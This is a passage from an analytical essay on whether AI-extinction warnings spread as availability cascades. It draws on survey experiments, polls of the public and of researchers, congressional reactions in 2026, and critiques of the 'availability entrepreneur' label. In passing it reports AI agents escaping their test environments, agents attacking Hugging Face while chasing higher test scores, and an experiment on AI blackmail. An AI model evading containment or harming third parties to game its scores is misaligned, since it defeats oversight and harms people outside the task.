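| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many, a few will seem to come true by chance, so they adjusted their results to account for this. Only the three starred differences clearly held up after the adjustment. The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In every group, people still considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones.

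The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the adjustment. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest study. The paper's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results support, but the results are evidence against the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems.

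Institutions are different because a newspaper with one AI reporter, or a committee with one free afternoon, has to choose which risks to examine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. Critics who say that such talk crowds out attention to data centers and bias are mostly complaining about institutions, and nobody has tested the effect on them with an experiment.

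### Longer warnings and a live audience

In one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms, including a passage comparing the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large the change was. The readers also had less faith in safety testing, though the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the difference. The study was inconclusive about whether the reading changed their views on humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction.

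The main part of the study compared texts that describe AI as though it were a person, using phrases such as "how they think", with versions that avoid this. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. A text's claims may matter more than the individual words that campaigners and editors choose with great care.

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

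The 20-point rise in the median may overstate the change, because the survey offered only seven ranges and a few people in the middle moving up one range could produce it. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

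The event had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the results. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who had just listened to him for an hour might have felt some pressure to agree. Still, the results suggest that newcomers change their minds more easily than people who already know the arguments.

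All these researchers measured opinions within minutes or hours. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a study of chatbots and general politics, found that one openly persuasive conversation during a survey had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in ordinary use. In another part of the study, an effect on opinions about social media had shrunk by about 40 percent after three weeks. Chatbots differ from news stories, but a headline that people scroll past on a phone probably affects their opinions less than one that a researcher pays them to read.

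### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment seems to have compared the same extinction warning when attributed to a scientist, an executive and an activist. The nearest one, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), tested 2,142 Americans. Some read a positive or negative text attributed either to a scientist or to the news media, while a control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The messenger mattered for only one of the many other outcomes measured, the wish to own an AI-enabled fridge.

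A dial test by the consultancy Engagious, in which people turned a dial up or down as they heard a message, suggests that some messengers do make a difference. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei to argue for concern about catastrophic risks, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and this version had "a sizable persuasive effect". The rounds were weeks apart and the attack had been in the news between them, so the new script may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits Coxon's own explanation for his large audience.

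In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) varied the subject of the message instead of the messenger. They asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, on six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

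This method only ranks messages against one another. A warning about extinction could rank below one about jobs every time and still persuade many people who heard it alone. Trippenbach and colleagues also want the public to demand AI regulation, so they were looking for what mobilizes people rather than what people believe.

### The same question, asked five times

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers. Because the question doesn't mention AI, the answers show what comes to mind without prompting, which is very close to what Tversky and Kahneman meant by availability. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results.

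| Survey | Named AI | Publicity since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | (ChatGPT had just come out) |
| April 2023 | 12% | Pause letter, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article |
| April 2024 | 15% | Hinton's departure, one-sentence statement, UK summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | Escaped AI agents, AI employees' appeal |

The share grew most slowly, from 12 to 15 percent, in the year when Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. That rise may not be real, because with about 300 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a change of five points. The fivefold increase since 2022 is much too large to be chance. About a third of it came in 2026, when AI agents were breaking out of their test environments, and all of it came before Coxon resigned.

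The Observatory recruits people through a website that pays them to take surveys, and they may know more about AI than most Americans. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34 percent means much by itself. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's resignation, so his effect on public opinion is unknown.

### Possible, probable or urgent

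People who name AI in such a survey are saying only that it could cause extinction. Polls about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how urgently governments should act can give very different impressions of what the same public thinks.

Pollsters have measured urgency by asking people whether they agree with the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Kestin and Soares report that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, two months after the statement's release. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed, while 93 percent of Soares's audience agreed before he spoke. These are three different groups, so the figures don't show a trend.

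Some of those who disagreed objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which had made the statement easy for experts to sign. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Such people might still support measures against the risk.

People can also agree that something should be a global priority while saying the same about twenty other problems. When they have to choose, they rank AI low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, around 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but this share had stayed about the same, and very few people were searching the internet for "AI extinction". These figures predate the incidents of 2026.

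A person can believe extinction is possible but put the chance at one in a thousand and vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power. Their average was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

### From campaign to Congress

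Kuran and Sunstein describe a common route from a campaign to a law. A group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group can testify and publicize its mission. Journalists spread the message, partly through leaks, and citizens join in through letters, phone calls and talk shows. The resulting law gives the group new opportunities to cause an uproar.

The events of 2023 only partly followed this route. The most famous Senate hearing, in May, gave a platform to an AI company, and Altman avoided the word "extinction". In July, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the pause letter, testified beside Amodei, which is closer to the pattern. In December, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attended a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", but the forum was private and so could bring little publicity.

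The British government was interested in the extinction claim before the best-known publicity for it. On May 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its statement six days later, and Sunak announced an international summit the week after that. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by then people in Downing Street and the White House were discussing the question. The statement can't have started this interest, but it gave politicians words to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it in October, adding that people needn't lose sleep over the risk.

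The summit met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration didn't mention extinction, presumably because so many governments had to agree on the text. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models. Three months later, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated but thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

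Two US senators published a plan in September 2023 to license advanced AI, but Congress did not enact it. President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, addresses catastrophes, but its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage is far below extinction.

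### September 2026

After Coxon resigned, politicians began commenting once the news had been covered. Within about two days of the resignation, Lichtenberg reports, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Democratic senator Mark Kelly saying that "Washington needs to wake up" and reports that Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress.

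These statements are better evidence of Coxon's influence than any poll, because they came so quickly and many referred to what he and his colleagues had said. But politicians can respond to a warning without changing their minds. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, but he had long wanted regulation. Cruz is a more interesting case because he tried in 2025 to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and he chairs a committee with power over such bills.

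Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members who wanted urgent action, most of them Democrats. The headline suggests more panic than the article describes. Lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage, and congressional leaders showed little urgency. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

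Trump said on September 10 that he wasn't worried about extinction. The Chinese report *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that he was worried about losing the AI race.

Kuran and Sunstein's pattern appeared more clearly later that month, when Hinton briefed senators with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress. Tegmark's group had been campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence for almost a year, and was now briefing people who could propose one. Coxon's post and the news coverage came before the briefing, so the publicity helped bring the campaigners to the legislators. Kuran and Sunstein would instead expect campaigners to get their publicity from legislators.

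| | 2023 | September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Sunak and von der Leyen quote the one-sentence statement; Bletchley declaration | Dozens of members of Congress ask for action; Trump is unworried by extinction |
| Proposals in Congress | Licensing plan | Sanders and Casar's pause and ban; Lieu's kill switch; special committee |
| Executive action | US order on safety tests, later revoked; UK testing institute | No comparable order prompted by Coxon |
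| New federal law | None | None |
| Rival causes | ChatGPT; companies' access to leaders | Escaped AI agents; anger about data centers; an approaching election |

Research on earlier AI debates suggests two ways publicity might influence politicians. Schiff and Schiff's (2024) *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* found that stories engaged American state legislators as much as expert information did. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices and recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar, so they measured interest, not agreement. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* found that public attention to AI tends to come before attention from federal policymakers. But public discussion influenced how policymakers discussed AI only when it was about economics.

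That fits what the House did in September 2026. Solender reports that with four working days left before the election, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a bill about data centers, which voters linked to their electricity costs, and gave no sign of planning anything broader. Many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority. One of them, Joe Morelle, said Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing, so the warnings were also useful in a campaign.

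Critics on both the left and the right doubted that Congress needed to respond to the risk of extinction. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that the government could use existing laws, and suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down because they were spending so much money. In *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, Chastain (2026) objected that the rules Sanders wanted could strengthen the technology monopolies he opposes. Sanders was still pressing for those rules when Chastain's article appeared on December 2, almost three months after Coxon's post.

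## Does calling someone an availability entrepreneur count against the warning?

People campaign for true claims as well as false ones, so calling someone an availability entrepreneur doesn't show that their warning is false. It does give a reason to be less impressed by how many people share the warning. Kuran and Sunstein could call certain scares mistaken because scientists had later measured the danger. Nobody can measure the danger of human extinction that way, so critics who use the label to dismiss the extinction claim are assuming the claim is mistaken without having shown it.

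### From "they made it famous" to "it isn't true"

A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Against the extinction claim, it goes like this:

1. People believe that AI could kill everyone because campaigners and the media have made the idea easy to call to mind.
2. Campaigners and the media could have done this just as well if the idea were false.
3. Therefore, the popularity of the idea is no evidence for it.

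If both premises are right, the conclusion follows. But critics often go further and mistakenly treat the claim as refuted. Suppose a school tests its fire bell at noon every Friday. Hearing the bell then is not evidence that the building is on fire or that it is safe, so anyone who wants to know has to check for other signs, such as smoke.

Evidence should make someone more confident in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent, then raises it to 6 percent because everybody seems so worried. If she learns that all the worry came from a single campaign that would have succeeded whether or not the claim was true, she should go back to 2 percent, but she has no reason to go lower.

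The premises are also weaker than they look. Publicity explains why some people believe the claim, but Yudkowsky was making it long before any large public campaign, and Hinton changed his mind after watching AI systems improve. A reader who has worked through Hinton's argument about sub-goals has a reason for concern that doesn't depend on how famous the argument is. Kuran and Sunstein also say that it isn't a cascade when millions of people react separately to the same alarming event. People who read about the attack on Hugging Face and became frightened on their own would be an example.

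A false claim would have spread somewhat less well. Kuran and Sunstein think campaigners are less likely to succeed when people have reliable information of their own. A rumor that a bridge has collapsed soon dies because people drive across the bridge. People have fewer ways to check the extinction claim, but they have some. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 made the claim easier to believe, but they were also evidence for one part of it, that companies cannot always contain their own systems.

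### What counts as a mistaken scare

Kuran and Sunstein would not accept their own term, "availability entrepreneur", as a rebuttal. They write that availability campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor" and starting a debate about long-neglected problems. Their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the rise of feminism as well as McCarthyism. In a footnote, they admit that they too use vivid stories to persuade readers that vivid stories persuade people.

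Their choice of examples is lopsided, though. They think the public overreacted in all three cases they describe at length: Love Canal, a scare about apples, and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. A reader could easily conclude that an availability entrepreneur is someone who frightens people about nothing.

When a cascade produces a widespread mistaken belief, Kuran and Sunstein call the result an "availability error". Anyone who uses the term has to show both that the belief is mistaken and that people hold it because of the cascade. Kuran and Sunstein offer no formal test for whether a belief is mistaken, and in practice they rely on what scientists found later.

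In the apple scare of 1989, for example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would develop cancer from it by the age of six. The group planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it, and the television program *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. A United Nations panel thought even that was too high and concluded that Alar wasn't dangerous to people. But Kuran and Sunstein cite two writers who maintained years later that the scare was based on solid science.

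People could argue about Alar with numbers because they had tests on rodents and could estimate how much of the chemical children ate. There is no comparable evidence for human extinction. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.1 percent. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to confirm that the campaigner was right. If everyone is still alive in 2050, that favors the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, because the campaigner had given survival a 90 percent chance and the skeptic 99.9 percent. Someone who had found the two equally credible beforehand should then favor the skeptic by about 53 to 47.

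Kuran and Sunstein's conditions can therefore hardly be met for the extinction claim as a whole, but they can be met for some beliefs related to it. Anyone who concluded from the news in May 2023 that ChatGPT was about to kill them was mistaken, as Dan Hendrycks himself told the Associated Press that day. Coxon's forecast that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027 can be checked after that date, although the word "could" makes it harder to prove wrong. Someone who becomes almost certain of extinction after reading one headline also overestimates the strength of the evidence, whatever happens later.

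Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can also falsely reassure people, which may cause large numbers of premature deaths. If the extinction claim is right, the laughter at the White House briefing in 2023 was an error of this sort. Nobody can say which side has made the error without first deciding how dangerous AI is, so calling someone an availability entrepreneur can't settle that question.

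"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" proposed, as one of its remedies, a public website that would give the probability of each risk, or a range, and set out both sides' arguments where scientists disagreed. That remedy would suit the extinction claim better than the label "availability entrepreneur" does. An entry on extinction from AI would have a very wide range and a long list of arguments.

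### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplification" raises a similar problem, because it suggests that the risk had a true level before somebody raised it. Kasperson and colleagues rejected this idea in 1988, writing that there is "no such thing" as a true risk that society then distorts, because people's responses are part of the risk. The radiation from Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, for example, but the accident cost the nuclear industry and the public a great deal.

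Yet they open the same paper by asking why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern, and they warn that people may underestimate other risks. It is hard to see how anyone can underestimate a risk that has no true size. In practice, they use the experts' figure as the baseline.

Critics objected to the metaphor of social amplification at once. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) summarizes two replies published in 1988. Steve Rayner objected that the metaphor placed the risk signal outside society, which then somehow amplified it. Arie Rip worried that it would encourage officials to correct the public when the experts may be the ones who are wrong.

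A risk researcher made the same complaint more recently in *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center. He wrote that someone who counts mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter still needs a way to decide how many are too many, and the framework doesn't provide one. He also thought that, in practice, calling a risk amplified stigmatizes that view of the risk. People often agree on how much attention a danger deserved only after a disaster. After the 2017 fire at London's Grenfell Tower, they decided that the danger had received too little. Residents had published warnings about the building's fire safety before the fire. They were trying to draw attention to a danger to get something done, so the label "availability entrepreneur" would have fitted them.

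In *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, Busby and Duckett (2012) propose treating amplification as an accusation people make to explain why others disagree with them. They studied how people talked about outbreaks of diseases that pass from animals to humans, and heard this accusation in clichés such as "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering", which people used long before researchers gave the accusation a technical name.

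Busby and Onggo describe the interviews behind this idea, which included interviews with farmers, mothers of young children, virologists and journalists. They had expected ordinary people to correct their first impressions when they heard what experts thought, but found no evidence that anyone did. People on every side kept their own view and found reasons why everyone else was exaggerating or playing down the danger. Some thought newspapers sensationalized bird flu to attract readers, while virologists thought newspapers understated it because journalists didn't understand the science. One group attributed the official reassurances to a conspiracy between industry and government. In the researchers' computer model, two groups' views moved much further apart when each group discounted the other's in this way.

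The argument about AI has gone much the same way. David Sacks attributed public fear to money spent on propaganda, and campaigners have attributed some executives' calm to their investments. Either side might be right about the other's motives, but such explanations make it easy to stop listening to the other side's arguments.

AI will either kill everyone or it won't, so people can be wrong about which. Public opinion affects the outcome only if it changes what companies and governments do. But there is no agreed probability to compare the warnings with.

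There is, however, a baseline for the message. Moussaïd and colleagues could measure how their chains of speakers distorted the news about triclosan because they knew which articles the first person had read. In the same way, anyone with a copy of the Center for AI Safety's statement can check that Business Post strengthened it by reporting that AI was already as dangerous as nuclear war, whatever they think of AI. But saying that a newspaper amplified the *risk* assumes that the risk is smaller than the newspaper made it sound.

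### Ten experts, or one expert ten times

The debunking argument works best against people who count heads. Suppose you think there is a 2 percent chance that the AI companies' present course leads to extinction, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that an expert who studies the question has a 60 percent chance of raising the alarm if the danger is real and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. One alarmed expert then doubles the odds. If *n* experts reach that judgment independently, the calculation is

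new odds = old odds × 2ⁿ.

Ten experts who independently raise the alarm multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance that the danger is real from 2 percent to about 95 percent. But if one expert studied the question and the other nine copied the answer, their warnings count as one, and the chance rises only to about 4 percent. Each expert who looked into the question and wasn't alarmed lowers the odds, because a lack of alarm is less likely if the danger is real (40 percent) than if it isn't (70 percent).

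| Who gave an opinion | Odds multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten alarmed experts, all independent | 1,024 | 95% |
| Ten alarmed experts, of whom seven copied the other three | 8 | 14% |
| Ten alarmed experts, of whom nine copied the first | 2 | 4% |
| Ten alarmed and ten unalarmed experts, all independent | 3.8 | 7% |

These numbers are invented, but the gap between 95 and 4 percent shows how much depends on something a list of names doesn't reveal. People are also bad at noticing the difference. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made a statement seem more valid, so one person repeating a claim can have the effect of several people each making it once.

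In practice, experts fall somewhere between copying and full independence. Agreement from someone who could have spotted a flaw in Hinton's reasoning, and didn't, is stronger evidence than agreement from someone who took his word for it. Experts can also agree because they have all seen the same evidence. If ten people read one thermometer and report the same temperature, they probably read it correctly, but the thermometer could still be wrong.

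The 350 signatures on the Center for AI Safety's sentence in May 2023 should count as fewer than 350 independent opinions. The organizers approached a few famous scientists first, so later signers could know who had already agreed. Many signers worked for the same few companies and universities and had watched the same systems improve. The list also leaves out anyone who read the sentence and decided not to sign, so it resembles the last row of the table with the unalarmed experts missing. But at least some signers reached their views separately. In 2011, Shane Legg named AI as his greatest worry for the century, and Hinton came to his view about twelve years later for his own reasons.

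### Asking researchers in private

Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to find out what people think when they have nothing to gain or lose by saying it. AI Impacts has run several large surveys of this kind among people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them about extinction in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023, after the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, was 5 percent both times.

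In a 2016 survey, researchers had also given a median probability of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. The typical researcher seems to have been somewhat worried before the publicity of 2023 and no more worried after it. The surveys don't rule out earlier influences, such as Elon Musk's public warnings about AI, which began in 2014.

If 5 percent is a typical estimate, then both Yudkowsky's near certainty of extinction and the view that the idea is nonsense are far from the professional consensus.

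The surveys have serious weaknesses. Only about 17 percent of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and about 15 percent in 2023. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, so the true median could be quite different. The surveys are also out of date, because AI has improved a lot since 2023 and they were done before any agents had attacked Hugging Face.

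The answers also depend on the wording. The median doubled to 10 percent in 2022 when AI Impacts limited the question to humans losing control of AI. The narrower kind of disaster can't be more likely than the broader kind that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same error when they judged an invasion of Poland *and* a break in diplomatic relations more likely than the break alone. In 2023 the researchers' forecasts also implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that machines could fully automate every job only by 2116. People with firm opinions would not give answers 69 years apart to such similar questions.

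Anonymity removes the fear of looking foolish, but a researcher who believes in the danger because Hinton does will say so just as sincerely in private. Kuran and Sunstein also warn that where events are hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than ordinary people who know how little they know, and human extinction from AI is among the hardest events to predict. A better survey would ask each researcher when they first became concerned and what changed their mind, so that readers could tell how many had reached their view independently.

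### Turning the label on Marc Andreessen

A fair way to test the label is to apply it to someone on the other side. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is a good choice because he has written about the theory. In his blog post *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important paper he has come across in 20 years. The post doesn't mention AI, but it opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with "an endless series of hobgoblins, most of them imaginary".

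By Kuran and Sunstein's definition, Andreessen is an availability entrepreneur. He has an agenda, since he wants governments to regulate AI lightly and is one of the main donors to Leading the Future. In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he published a long essay arguing that AI would save the world and comparing fear of it to earlier moral panics. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder". Lois Gibbs had used the same word at Love Canal. The definition also requires an understanding of how attention works, and Andreessen meets this requirement more clearly than almost anyone who has warned about extinction, because he has explained in public how attention works.

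None of this shows that Andreessen is wrong about AI. His 2023 essay argued that it is a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill people, since it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. One good objection is that in 2026, AI agents trying to raise their test scores attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the effect on the company was the same whether or not they wanted anything. Unlike his investments, this counts against his reasoning. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky as an availability entrepreneur would have to dismiss Andreessen too.

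Andreessen accepts the principle, writing that "you cannot judge the importance of a topic" by whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is. He also admits that his post is an attempt to start a cascade about cascades, and describes startup founders as availability entrepreneurs for their own products.

### When the label explains something

The label helps explain differences that the evidence can't. Kuran and Sunstein point out that the French largely accepted nuclear power while Americans feared it, although the physics is the same in both countries. Part of the difference must come from what people in each country heard, and from whom. The label can also help explain why one message reached the public and a similar one did not. For example, Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in a video title. Knowing this helps readers understand why Anthropic's experiment became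 famous, and gives them a good reason to check how large a part the murder played in the company's paper.

In examples like these, the person using the label can point to a particular choice, such as a new title, a release date or a missing "if". A critic who can't point to one is probably just expressing dislike. The accusation is also uninformative if any evidence would support it. The editorial that called the alarm of September 2026 inorganic argued that public relations has "no accidents". By that reasoning, a badly timed warning would presumably have been part of the plan too.

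A different weakness of Andreessen's own use of the term is that it covers nearly everyone. In his post, politicians, professors, activists and nonprofits all exist to start cascades, and so does anybody who writes a tweet. The label therefore fits Yudkowsky, Andreessen himself, suicide hotlines and clothing companies, so you learn nothing about any of them from it.
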